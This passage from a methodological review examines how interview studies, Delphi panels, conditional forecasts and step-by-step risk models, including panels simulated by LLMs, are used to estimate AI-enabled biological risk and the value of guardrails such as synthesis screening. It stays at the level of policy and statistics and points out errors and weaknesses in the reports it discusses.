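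The fourth organiser, INHR, runs a dialogue with the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, that includes experts from China, Russia, India and the United States. In December 2025 INHR published *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, which lists 20 recommendations. Participants took part as individuals, and the text does not necessarily reflect all their views. Fourteen organisations endorse it, including INHR's own Geneva branch. The Center's experts helped draft the text, but the Center is not listed as an endorser because it never makes institutional endorsements, so an organisation's absence from the list does not always mean it disagrees.

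The 14 organisations endorse some measures more firmly than others. They ask governments to "establish" synthesis screening policies and to "require" regular safety evaluations for the most serious risks. But they ask governments only to "consider whether and how to limit open access" to the weights of certain models. INHR doesn't explain the difference, but softer wording is a common way to get every party to agree. Reporting simply that 14 organisations support limits on open models would be misleading.

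### What the 130 interviews measured

Zhang and colleagues ran one of the few projects of this kind to publish counts. They interviewed 130 people over ten weeks and reported that about 76% were concerned about the misuse of AI in biology and 74% wanted new governance frameworks. They also asked about synthesis screening, including functional screening, which checks what a sequence is likely to do as well as which known sequences it resembles.

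| Theme | Industry (43) | Government (29) | Academia (41) | Policy groups (17) | All (130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI misuse is urgent | 30 (70%) | 19 (66%) | 34 (83%) | 16 (94%) | 99 (76%) |
| Governance standards needed | 24 (56%) | 21 (72%) | 35 (85%) | 16 (94%) | 96 (74%) |
| Supports functional screening | 25 (58%) | 15 (52%) | 24 (59%) | 12 (71%) | 76 (58%) |
| Current screening inadequate | 10 (23%) | 13 (45%) | 24 (59%) | 14 (82%) | 61 (47%) |

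Zhang and colleagues say they chose people to reflect a range of roles, disciplines and viewpoints. They don't say how they found them or how many refused, and they name institutions but not individuals. The mix of sectors matters because rates of agreement differed so much between them. Overall, 47% called current screening inadequate, but if each of the four sectors had supplied the same number of people and each sector's rate had stayed the same, the figure would have been a majority, at 52%.

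The percentages are also not a reliable measure of agreement. For each theme, the researchers scored an interview 1 if it contained a "substantial mention" and 0 if it did not. A comment could qualify by showing "support, engagement, or direct relevance", so someone who argued at length that fears of misuse were exaggerated might have counted towards the 76%. A 0 could mean that the person disagreed or that the subject never came up. The researchers do not report having a second person code the interviews independently, which is the usual check on this kind of judgement.

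The interviewers asked what risks people anticipated, what gaps they saw and which interventions were most needed to strengthen safeguards. Most people who answer those questions will mention misuse and governance, so the 76% and 74% figures are better evidence of what experts talk about when asked about risk than of how many would support a particular rule.

The text also contains errors that readers can find only because the report gives counts, not just words like "many" and "most". Zhang and colleagues state that 91.8% of those who stressed the urgency of misuse also found current screening inadequate, but this reverses the calculation. Of the 61 people who found screening inadequate, 56 (91.8%) stressed urgency. Those 56 were only 57% of the 99 people who stressed urgency. Zhang and colleagues also describe support for functional screening as especially strong in government and industry,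 although those two sectors had the lowest rates of support.

### How to read "experts agreed"

The projects differ most in whether readers can see who took part and whether those people approved the text.

| Source | Experts | Names published | Who approved the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and colleagues, guardrails report | More than 25 | 19 | The authors; some experts commented on drafts |
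| Teran, two working groups | More than 50 | None | No approval by participants reported |
| Teran, winter scan | 21 | None in the web edition | No approval by experts reported |
| NTI, Forum statement | 43 so far | All | Every signatory |
| Federation of American Scientists, roundtable | More than 50 | None, only a few offices | The authors |
| RAND, Paris workshop | About 25 | None in the summary | No approval by participants reported |
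| InterAcademy Partnership, Trieste trial | 38 | All, in an annex | Participants accepted a preliminary version |
| INHR, dialogue | Not stated | 14 organisations | The 14 organisations |
| Zhang and colleagues, interviews | 130 | None, only institutions | The authors |

A claim of agreement is weak when it uses a word such as "many" without giving a count. In a meeting of 50, "several" could mean four people, and the other 46 may have disagreed, had no opinion or not considered the point. A useful count also includes the number of people who considered the point, because silence in an open discussion doesn't show whether someone agrees.

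It is also a bad sign if the organisers publish no list of participants, because readers then can't tell whether the people who would have to live with a guardrail took part, or whether two reports drew on the same experts. Reports in this field often share experts. NTI's guardrails report has four authors, all of whom signed the Forum's statement. Four of the report's 19 named participants also signed it, as did four of the 130-interview study's authors. One of NTI's authors, Nicole Wheeler, also briefed the Trieste meeting on an earlier NTI report. Claire Qureshi, who took part in the guardrails project and signed the statement, heads Sentinel Bio, which helped fund that project and later endorsed INHR's recommendations.

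When several reports reach the same conclusion after consulting some of the same people, they should count for less than the same number of independent confirmations. The overlap isn't improper, and much of it is hard to avoid. An unnamed expert in *Anonymous answers*, a collection of views published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that only a small group worldwide had spent more than a few hundred hours on the problem.

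Finally, the experts may never have had a chance to object to the text. Authors can misunderstand a comment, or give a passing remark more weight than the speaker intended, and the speaker finds out only after publication. Letting the experts review the draft corrects many of these errors, but it establishes agreement only if the organisers also ask whether they accept the recommendations and report how many do not.

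### What the method does well

Interviews and meetings can be much faster than a formal committee. Teran finished her interviews on 1 April 2026, and the same spring edition covered that month's new models. But the speed depends on the organisers. The Federation of American Scientists published the findings of a one-day roundtable seven months after it was held.

People may also speak more freely when nobody will quote them by name. DNA suppliers that don't screen their orders told Zhang and colleagues that the reasons were cost, technical limits and complexity. Investigators, including those at the FBI, wanted screening tools that showed more clearly how certain a result was. Anyone designing a screening rule needs this information, and a company is unlikely to explain at a public hearing why it doesn't screen.

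Interviews are best at finding options the organisers had not thought of. An interviewee can suggest a new proposal and explain how it might fail, whereas a survey respondent can rate only the proposals on the form. NTI has built three of the measures that came out of its 2024 interviews: the metadata standard, a method for screening what users enter into protein design tools, and the tiered system in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). Organisers who also need to know how many experts support each option can start with interviews, then run a survey on the resulting list in which everyone answers every question.

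## Survey rounds: the Delphi process

*How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* (Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues, 2026) traces the Delphi process, which surveys experts in repeated rounds, to the US military in the 1950s. The military wanted experts to agree without round-table discussions, which strong personalities can dominate. The process is now common in health research. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues for using it for biological AI because experts on biological attacks mostly have to reason about events that have not happened, whereas experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of incident records.

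### What each step is for

The organisers draw up a list of questions, often from interviews or published research, and each expert answers alone. This way nobody hears the most senior person's view before forming their own. The answers are anonymous within the panel, so a junior researcher can contradict a famous professor, and either can change their mind without embarrassment.

After each round the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, ideally with the reasons people gave. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, point out that some experts disagree only because they understood a definition differently. Feedback can clear up such misunderstandings, so any disagreement that remains is more likely to be real.

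Feedback also pressures people to conform. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* cites an experiment in which participants were more likely to move towards the group's view when they learned that over 75% of the panel shared it. In another experiment, people revised their answers less often if they could see their previous ones. Organisers can better tell whether an argument or the majority changed someone's mind if they collect reasons as well as ratings.

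The experts then answer again. Just over half of the 287 studies in the review used three rounds, and about a third used two. Ideally the organisers stop when the answers stop changing, but only 9% of the studies reported using that rule. Dropouts are a common problem and can inflate agreement, because people with minority opinions may be the most likely to leave. Suppose 14 of 20 experts support a guardrail, which is 70%. If two of the six opponents skip the next round, support rises to 14 of 18, or 78%, although nobody has changed their mind.

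Finally, before seeing any answers, the organisers should decide what share of the panel must agree for there to be a consensus. Otherwise they can pick whichever threshold gives the result they want. Only 36% of the studies reported setting the threshold in advance. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* mentions a review that found thresholds as low as 20%, at which a panel could claim a consensus both for and against the same guardrail.

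### A Delphi study of synthetic bioweapons

In *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026) used a Delphi process to examine how synthetic biology, the design and redesign of biological parts and organisms, could combine with AI and other technologies to produce new bioweapons. They also asked how governments and institutions should respond. The project had a 30-month grant of 150,000 euros, according to the German Foundation for Peace Research's *Synthetic biological weapons* (2024).

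The researchers approached 25 experts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, some of them recommended by people already taking part. Thirteen agreed to an interview.

| Stage | Date | Experts | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual interviews | February 2024 | 13 | Open questions, not sent in advance |
| Scenario workshop | April 2024 | 10 | Discussion of three invented attacks |
| Two survey rounds | Between the interviews and August 2024 | 12 | 131 items, then 121 |
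| Survey workshop | August 2024 | 10 | Discussion of results and ideas for recommendations |

The workshop members also helped to write a fourth attack scenario. Sabra and colleagues withheld those results as a possible information hazard.

Six of the 13 experts came from government or military bodies, including Germany's public health institute and the Swiss laboratory for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. Three worked at universities or research institutes, and two represented a national academy and an association of synthetic biologists. The one industry member was a former director of a DNA synthesis company. The last member was a consultant who represented NTI and a related biosecurity organisation, so this panel also overlaps with the network behind many of the interview reports.

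Sabra and colleagues did not invite any AI experts. They wanted to keep the focus on biosecurity and were unsure what specialists in other technologies would add, but they now say that an AI expert, especially one on biological design tools, "might have been an asset". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends that a panel on AI and biological risk include specialists in biological weapons and biodefence, as well as biosecurity experts who can judge what an AI model's test scores mean in practice. The 2024 panel was strong on weapons and defence, but its selection process did not ensure that any member could interpret AI test results.

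### What counted as consensus

Sabra and colleagues defined consensus as 80% of the panel giving the same answer to a yes-or-no question, or 75% on a rating scale. They expected a wide range of opinions, so they added two lower grades. An item reached "strong tendential consensus" if 75% of the answers fell within two neighbouring points on the scale, and "weak tendential consensus" if 75% fell within three. They classified anything below that as dissent.

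In this invented example, 12 experts rate how well four guardrails would work, from 1 (very badly) to 5 (very well). Nine experts make up 75% of the panel.

| Guardrail | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks by DNA suppliers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 2 | Consensus: nine chose 4 |
| Testing before release | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | Strong tendential: nine chose 4 or 5 |
| Filtering training data | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Weak tendential: ten chose 2, 3 or 4 |
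| Banning open release | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Dissent: no three neighbouring answers hold nine people |

The odd result is for filtering training data, which counts as "consensus" even though four experts think it would work badly, four think it would work well and four are in the middle.

The weak test is also easy to pass by chance. If all 12 experts answered a five-point scale at random, any three neighbouring points would cover 60% of the scale and receive about seven of the 12 answers on average. The chance of nine or more answers landing there is about 23%. But the panel can pass with any of three such groups of points (1 to 3, 2 to 4 or 3 to 5). Allowing for cases in which more than one group qualifies, the chance of passing is 54%.

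| Test, with 12 random answers | Five-point scale | Three-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Nine on the same point | 0.03% | 1.2% |
| Strong tendential: nine within two neighbouring points | 5.9% | 70% |
| Weak tendential: nine within three neighbouring points | 54% | 100% |

The weak test can't fail on a three-point scale, because three neighbouring points cover the whole scale. Sabra and colleagues used three-point scales for three of their questions. The yes-or-no test is much stricter. It requires ten of the 12 panellists to agree, which would happen about 4% of the time if they answered at random.

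Experts don't answer at random, but those who are unsure often choose a rating near the middle, and if all 12 ratings fall between 2 and 4, the item always passes the weak test. A weak tendential consensus is therefore hardly evidence of agreement. A strong one on a five-point scale is better evidence, although in a survey of over 100 items a few could still pass by chance.

The choice of scale matters even with ordinary thresholds. Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, had 87 patients awaiting knee replacements rate the same 19 treatment goals on three scales, each with a 75% threshold for consensus. In the first survey, 14 goals reached consensus on the three-point scale, six on the five-point scale and 15 on the nine-point scale. The results probably differed mainly because only the top answer counted on the five-point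 scale, while the top three counted on the nine-point one.

An organiser with a small panel can set a higher threshold for consensus. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* required 85% agreement for this reason, and reported whatever still fell short after three rounds as a difference of opinion.

Threshold and scale will matter just as much if companies use Delphi panels to decide when an AI model is dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, includes a made-up example in which eight biosecurity experts agree over three rounds that a test score above 65% would be highly concerning. The example gives the experts' backgrounds but not how many had to agree. If five were enough, the other three might have wanted a much lower limit.

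### Few experts changed their minds

Surveys are repeated to let people reconsider, but Sabra and colleagues report that most of their experts kept roughly the same answers even after seeing other people's reasons. The experts' views may have been settled already, or the reasons may have been too brief to persuade anyone, but the researchers can't tell which.

They also could not measure stability, or how consistently people answer from one round to the next. After the first round they removed the questions that had already reached consensus, cutting the survey from 23 questions to 20. This saves the experts' time, but nobody knows whether the agreement on those questions would have lasted. *Towards a standardised definition of full-time culture* is a plan for a Delphi study of Norwegian nursing that would report both how many people agree and how consistent their answers are across rounds.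 An organiser who wants to report both has to repeat at least some of the agreed questions.

The experts were anonymous only in the surveys. In the workshops they could see and hear one another, as is normal in this version of the method, called a group Delphi. Sabra and colleagues acknowledge that this may have let people follow the majority or say what seemed acceptable. They had planned to reduce the problem by splitting the experts into small mixed groups, but the experts objected and wanted to talk as one group. The panel also sketched its policy recommendations, the part of the study most useful to governments, at the August workshop, where it had the least protection against group pressure.

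### What the rounds revealed

Even so, the surveys produced findings that a roundtable summary could easily have missed. The most striking is the panel's ranking of five kinds of biological threat by how much they worried its members. Sabra and colleagues turned the answers into points and added them up.

| Threat | Points |
|---|---|
| Natural outbreak | 54 |
| Accidental release of a natural pathogen | 42 |
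| Deliberate release of a natural pathogen | 39 |
| Accidental release of a genetically modified pathogen | 39 |
| Deliberate release of a genetically modified pathogen | 31 |

An attack with a modified pathogen, the threat that the project was set up to study, came last in the experts' ranking of concerns. Sabra and colleagues deserve credit for publishing this result, though they leave it out of their abstract. "Concern" can cover both how likely an attack is and how bad it would be, so experts might have put this one last because it seemed unlikely, even if they expected it to do great harm. Asking about likelihood and harm separately would have settled the matter.

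The experts expected the threat to grow. Eleven of the 12 thought synthetic agents might become more relevant than conventional ones within 50 years, and eight thought this might happen within ten. The article gives the second figure as 73%, which is eight of the eleven, but it is 67% of the whole panel.

The panel named AI protein design tools, machine learning for chemistry and LLMs as the most relevant of the fields converging with synthetic biology. Its top three answers to a separate question, about which advances might cause biosecurity problems within ten years, were benchtop DNA synthesisers, research that gives pathogens new abilities, and synthetic versions of substances that regulate the body. The panel had no AI specialist, so its view of the AI tools is weak evidence. That view also concerns the tools of 2024, and the article came out 20 months after the last workshop.

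The survey also separated agreement about a problem from agreement about what to do. The panel reached consensus that experts themselves know too little about biological weapons, and it ranked raising awareness as the most effective way to improve biosecurity. But it did not reach full consensus on how to raise awareness, and the leading idea, incentives, had only weak tendential support. If the panel had met instead, a summary that participants agreed on the need to raise awareness might have hidden the lack of consensus on how to do it.

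The panel similarly agreed that biosafety legislation was sufficient in 2024, but that existing rules and safeguards would not keep up with synthetic biology. A government could reasonably conclude that it should review its rules often rather than replace them now.

### From votes to recommendations

Sabra and colleagues describe their policy recommendations as "consensus-driven" in their abstract, but the article does not report that the panel voted on the final text. At the August workshop, the experts collected ideas and "roughly sketched" them out. The researchers afterwards wrote the full recommendations from their notes, also drawing on other published proposals. The article lists 36 recommendations under four headings.

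| Heading | Nearest reported vote | Examples with no reported vote |
|---|---|---|
| Raise awareness | Ranked most effective, with strong tendential consensus | Regular compulsory training for researchers; awards and certificates; advisory committees that include citizens |
| Improve training and monitoring | Consensus that poor training and weak control of access to high-security laboratories are major weaknesses | Continuous audits of AI tools; supervised trials of high-risk AI; digital signatures for gene libraries |
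| Make governance more adaptable | Consensus that governance can't adapt quickly enough | Regional coordination centres; a council to link them; peer reviews between regions |
| Strengthen treaties | Consensus on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention and preventing proliferation | Binding international agreements on AI; international AI-biosecurity task forces |

The broad headings follow from the votes. The specific measures, including all those aimed at AI, may be sensible, but a reader can't tell whether two panel members or all 12 supported them. The researchers also write that governance still relies on "antiquated regulations", which is harsher than the panel's verdict on biosafety law, although biosafety mainly concerns accidents and they were writing about governance more broadly. Their discussion of national differences over regulation comes from other publications, not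 from the survey.

BOKU University, where two of the four researchers work, introduces the list with "the authors make the following recommendations". This wording is more accurate than "consensus-driven", and a minister citing the study should use it.

### What larger panels have done better

*A multinational Delphi consensus to end the COVID-19 public health threat* (Lazarus, Romero and colleagues, 2022) reports a Delphi process with 386 experts from 112 countries and territories. Four chairs chose a core group of 40, who nominated others, and the team then searched the research literature for people from countries with few or no nominees. These steps extended the panel beyond the organisers' own contacts, though they don't make it representative. At least 81% of the panel answered in each later round.

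The biggest difference from the bioweapons study is that the panel voted on the recommendations themselves. The experts could suggest changes to draft recommendations in the second round, and they voted on the revised wording in the third. For each of the 57 recommendations, readers can look up how many experts agreed, somewhat agreed, somewhat disagreed or disagreed with the exact text.

The experts could also say they were not qualified to answer. On one statement about the virus spreading between animals, 14% chose this option. Without it, they would have had to guess or leave the question blank, and a guess looks like an informed answer. A panel on biological AI would benefit even more, since few people know both virology and machine learning.

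Lazarus and colleagues also listed the six recommendations that at least 5% of the panel opposed. The most disputed, opposed by 18%, was to consider paying people or giving them other economic incentives to get vaccinated. They also checked whether views differed by type of employer or by the income level of the expert's country, a comparison that a panel of 12 is too small to support.

Average agreement with the recommendations rose from 93% to 98% between rounds, counting people who only somewhat agreed. The feedback may have improved the text, as Lazarus and colleagues infer, but rewriting can also make a recommendation so broad that nobody objects. Because near-universal agreement gives little indication of what to do first, they also had the experts rank the recommendations within each topic.

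A small panel can vote on its final wording. The panel for *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention* was about the same size as the one on bioweapons. A statement passed only if at least ten experts, or 75% of the panel, agreed with both the statement and the evidence for it. Anyone who disagreed had to explain why, and the organisers rewrote the statements that fell short and sent them out again. Every member took part in both survey rounds and the final meeting.

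Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues (2021), in *80 questions for UK biological security*, also combined a survey with open discussion. Their 41 experts from universities, government and industry put together 450 research questions, and 32 of the experts voted anonymously, each only in the areas they knew well. A workshop of 35 then cut the list to 80. Kemp and colleagues state that some participants may not endorse every question. Industry had only one representative, so the list is weak evidence of what companies think.

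A large panel is less useful if the questions are too broad. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025, mostly asking for probabilities and ratings, and published the data. The experts said governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI had the most responsibility for dealing with the risks. But the survey grouped bioweapons with cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, so the results can't show which biological guardrails the experts would choose. Twelve people answering a precise question about managed access may be more useful to a regulator than hundreds rating "weapons" in general.

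A panel of any size can agree on a wrong answer. In mid-2024, Pantanowitz and colleagues gave three LLMs 180 questions about the future of AI in pathology. A panel of 24 human experts had already reached consensus on 141 of them. The researchers asked each model every question five times and treated the five answers as a panel. At every setting they tried, the models reached consensus more often than the humans did. Five answers from one model come from the same training, so their agreement adds little evidence. Agreement is also weaker evidence, to a lesser degree, when experts have read the same reports and worked in the same institutes.

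## Asking experts for probabilities

Two members of a Delphi panel can agree that AI poses a "significant" biological risk when one means a chance of one in ten and the other means one in ten thousand. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that forecasts in such words are also hard to prove wrong. Almost any outcome can be made to fit a forecast that damage will rise "significantly", whereas a reviewer can see that a forecast of a tenfold rise was mistaken if the damage hardly changes. A regulator can also compare a numerical forecast with a limit. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

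An organiser can estimate how much a guardrail would help by asking for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities given on the assumption that an event has happened or a policy is in place. Each expert estimates the risk without the guardrail and then with it, and the difference is the expert's expected benefit. A rating of 4 out of 5 for synthesis screening doesn't show whether the expert thinks screening would remove a tenth of the risk or nine-tenths.

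### The 2025 forecasting study

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts of this kind from 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. They did the study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, for the Forecasting Research Institute, which develops and tests forecasting methods. According to TIME, the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025.

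The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. Twenty-seven of the 46 experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one of the two. The institute invited the superforecasters because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

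People who attend biosecurity workshops may worry more about misuse than most biologists do, so the panel was not a neutral sample. The organisers also recruited no group for its knowledge of AI. That omission matters less for conditional forecasts, because the organisers state what the AI can do and the experts only judge what would follow.

The participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. In a later survey, the institute asked about almost the same event and counted accidental releases as well as attacks. If the experts in 2025 did the same, part of their baseline estimate reflects laboratory accidents unrelated to AI.

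| What the experts had to assume | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and synthesis screening in place | 0.4% |

The survey covered 13 scenarios about what LLMs could do, and the superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'. In the scenario with the highest figure here, an LLM matches the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

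TIME reported the study under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The headline is accurate only if the experts would still answer 1.5% now that they know an AI has passed the test. Some of them may have treated a high score as a sign that AI would be very useful in a real laboratory. If models can pass the test without being much help there, those experts would probably lower their forecasts. The institute told TIME it planned to survey the same people again.

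### What the guardrails included

The 0.4% forecast assumes that the most advanced AI models are proprietary, with their weights kept private, and are protected against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. It also assumes that major economies require DNA and RNA suppliers to screen both customers and orders.

The Forecasting Research Institute mentions screening and protection against jailbreaking in its key findings, but mentions keeping weights private only later in its summary. A minister who read only the key findings could easily think the first two measures were enough. Keeping weights private is much more contentious than either. The 14 organisations behind INHR's recommendations, for instance, asked governments only to "consider" limits on open access.

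The 0.4% is also a forecast for the whole package, so it doesn't show how much any single measure contributes. It doesn't apply to weaker versions either, such as the US screening policy of November 2026, which covers only buyers with federal life-science funding and falls well short of a legal duty on suppliers in every major economy.

AI raises the median forecast of the risk from 0.3% to 1.25%, an increase of 0.95 percentage points. The guardrails lower it to 0.4%, a drop of 0.85 points, which removes about 89% of the risk that AI adds, or 68% of the total risk. Calculating this benefit from the 1.5% figure would be a mistake, because that figure comes from a different scenario. The mistake is easy to make because the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the 1.5% and the 0.4% but leaves out the 1.25%.

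Even the correct figure of 89% is not any expert's own estimate, because the median answer can come from a different expert on each question. In this invented example, five experts produce the same medians as the study.

| Expert | Baseline | With AI | With AI and guardrails | Share of added risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% | 50% |
| B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 25% |
| C | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.87% | 40% |
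| D | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0.3% | 100% |
| E | 2% | 6% | 4% | 50% |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.4% | 50% |

Subtracting the medians suggests that the guardrails remove 89% of the added risk, but the typical expert in this example thinks they remove half. The real panel's estimates may have been much closer to 89%. An organiser can avoid this problem by calculating the share of added risk that each expert thinks the guardrails remove, then reporting the median and spread of those shares.

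Conditional forecasts can also mislead because experts may infer more from an assumption than the organiser intends. An expert asked to imagine that every major economy requires screening may wonder why they all passed such a law. If the expert supposes that a near-disaster prompted it, they will imagine a more dangerous world and give screening too little credit. If they suppose that governments had become more careful in general, they will give it too much. The organiser can reduce this problem by telling experts to keep everything else the same.

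### The spread behind the median

The charts in the institute's summary show a confidence interval around each median. This interval indicates how precisely the survey measured the middle answer, and it can be narrow even when the experts' answers differ widely.

The later survey shows the disagreement more clearly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were 0.005% or lower and a quarter were 1% or higher, so the upper quartile was 200 times the lower.

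A gap that wide can matter more than the effect of AI. If someone puts the baseline risk at 0.005%, a fivefold increase raises it to only 0.025%, still far below what the most worried quarter of respondents believe it is already. Two people could therefore agree on how much AI multiplies the risk and still disagree about whether to act.

Parry and colleagues also asked how the results of future laboratory trials would change people's forecasts. The median forecast was a 1.3% risk if half the novices with LLMs succeeded at the core tasks, and 0.3% if only 5% did. The 1.3% is close to the 1.25% from the 2025 study, although the tasks were different. The same institute designed both surveys, so the similarity is better evidence that its questions produce consistent answers than that the answers are right.

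The forecasts moved much closer together in a follow-up three months later. By then the participants had seen both the result of a real trial and one another's forecasts, so nobody can tell how much of the new agreement came from the evidence and how much from the wish to conform.

### Righetti's model: one step at a time

Instead of asking for the risk of an epidemic directly, an analyst can divide it into steps, estimate each one and multiply. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did this for attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people. He also worked on the institute's study. His model has six parameters:

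- how many people there are with a given level of training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- what share could also get through the practical obstacles, such as synthesis screening and the police
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic, which he defines as more than 10,000 deaths
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti drew on past cases, comparisons with other fields, interviews and survey data, and gave ranges for the most uncertain parameters. He then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picked a random value from each range, multiplied the values and recorded the answer. After 100,000 repetitions, the answers showed which results were likely and how uncertain they were.

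His main scenario assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus from 1% to 11% and also helps with planning an attack. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates.

| Estimate | Baseline (90% range) | With AI help (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus, Righetti | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
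| Annual chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The number of capable people grows about elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic grows only about sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people come from groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with doctorates. A critic who disagrees can change that one assumption and see how the result changes, which isn't possible with a single overall forecast.

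Writing out the steps also makes mistakes easier to find. Righetti's executive summary gives 33% for one of the figures on practical obstacles, while his results tables give 26%. In the tables he labels this parameter as the share of people who would be "caught or stopped", but in a footnote he calls it the success rate, which fits the numbers better.

The reviewers' estimates are reassuring but not independent, because they were responding to Righetti's analysis. The institute also helped to run his survey. On one parameter, whether any known virus design could cause an epidemic, survey answers split into a high group and a low group, so the median would have been far from almost everyone's answer. Some participants had also misunderstood the question. Righetti gave those answers little weight and relied largely on private conversations with experts. He withheld some details as sensitive.

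His 0.15% and the institute's 0.3% are estimates of different things. He used a lower death threshold, which raises his estimate, but he left out states, larger groups and accidents, which lowers it.

### SaferAI's method

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has combined a step-by-step risk model with a panel of experts. Murray and colleagues divide the risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm that follows. They first estimate each factor without AI. Then they ask experts how each factor would change if the hardest task an AI could do were a particular item from a published test. Once the panel has answered for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, the team can convert a new AI system's test score into an estimate of risk without consulting the experts again.

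The experts follow a modified Delphi process called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". They answer alone, discuss their answers as a group and then answer again. For every question, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. This format is meant to make them consider how wrong they could be.

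So far SaferAI has mainly used the method for cyberattacks. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on only one of the nine attack scenarios, a type of ransomware attack, which alone could require 50 sets of estimates from each person. In the Monte Carlo simulation, the researchers drew all the values for each run from a single expert, which keeps each person's answers together and so avoids the problem with subtracting medians.

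Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions because the results were so uncertain. Biological risk is even harder to quantify. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applied the same structure to it and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical limit, though the exercise helped identify what evidence was missing.

A panel that has to compare guardrails needs estimates for each step towards harm, because a direct forecast of the total risk doesn't show which step a guardrail would affect. In a LessWrong discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a commenter favored direct forecasts, arguing that cybersecurity experts would give better estimates if they were told everything an AI model could do and simply asked for the annual risk. Errors do multiply in a risk model with many steps. If all six of Righetti's parameters were too high by a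 factor of two, his estimate of deaths would be 64 times too high. A risk model can also miss a route to harm that an expert would have considered. The panel can therefore ask for a direct forecast as well, to check the total.

### AI systems as panel members

Because few people know about both AI and biological weapons, some researchers have tried using LLMs as additional experts. Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists and had it answer as each one. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times Claude's.

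The five simulated experts also differed less from one another than the humans did. This could reflect real agreement or the use of one model for all five. They sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could do harder tasks, although they were told in the instructions that it could do all the easier ones too. The humans also made mistakes. One gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, which they had apparently ignored.

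Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, had LLMs fill every role in a Delphi process, including the mediator who summarises each round. To check accuracy, they used a simpler single-round process in which panels of five simulated experts predicted how well AI agents would do on cybersecurity tests. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty, and the ranges they called plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test.

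Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated panels to repeat three human studies, two on cyberattacks and one on sea-level rise. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most questions and differed most on distant projections and open-ended counts. In one case the written reasons showed that a question was ambiguous, so the researchers reworded it and ran it again, which could take months with a human panel.

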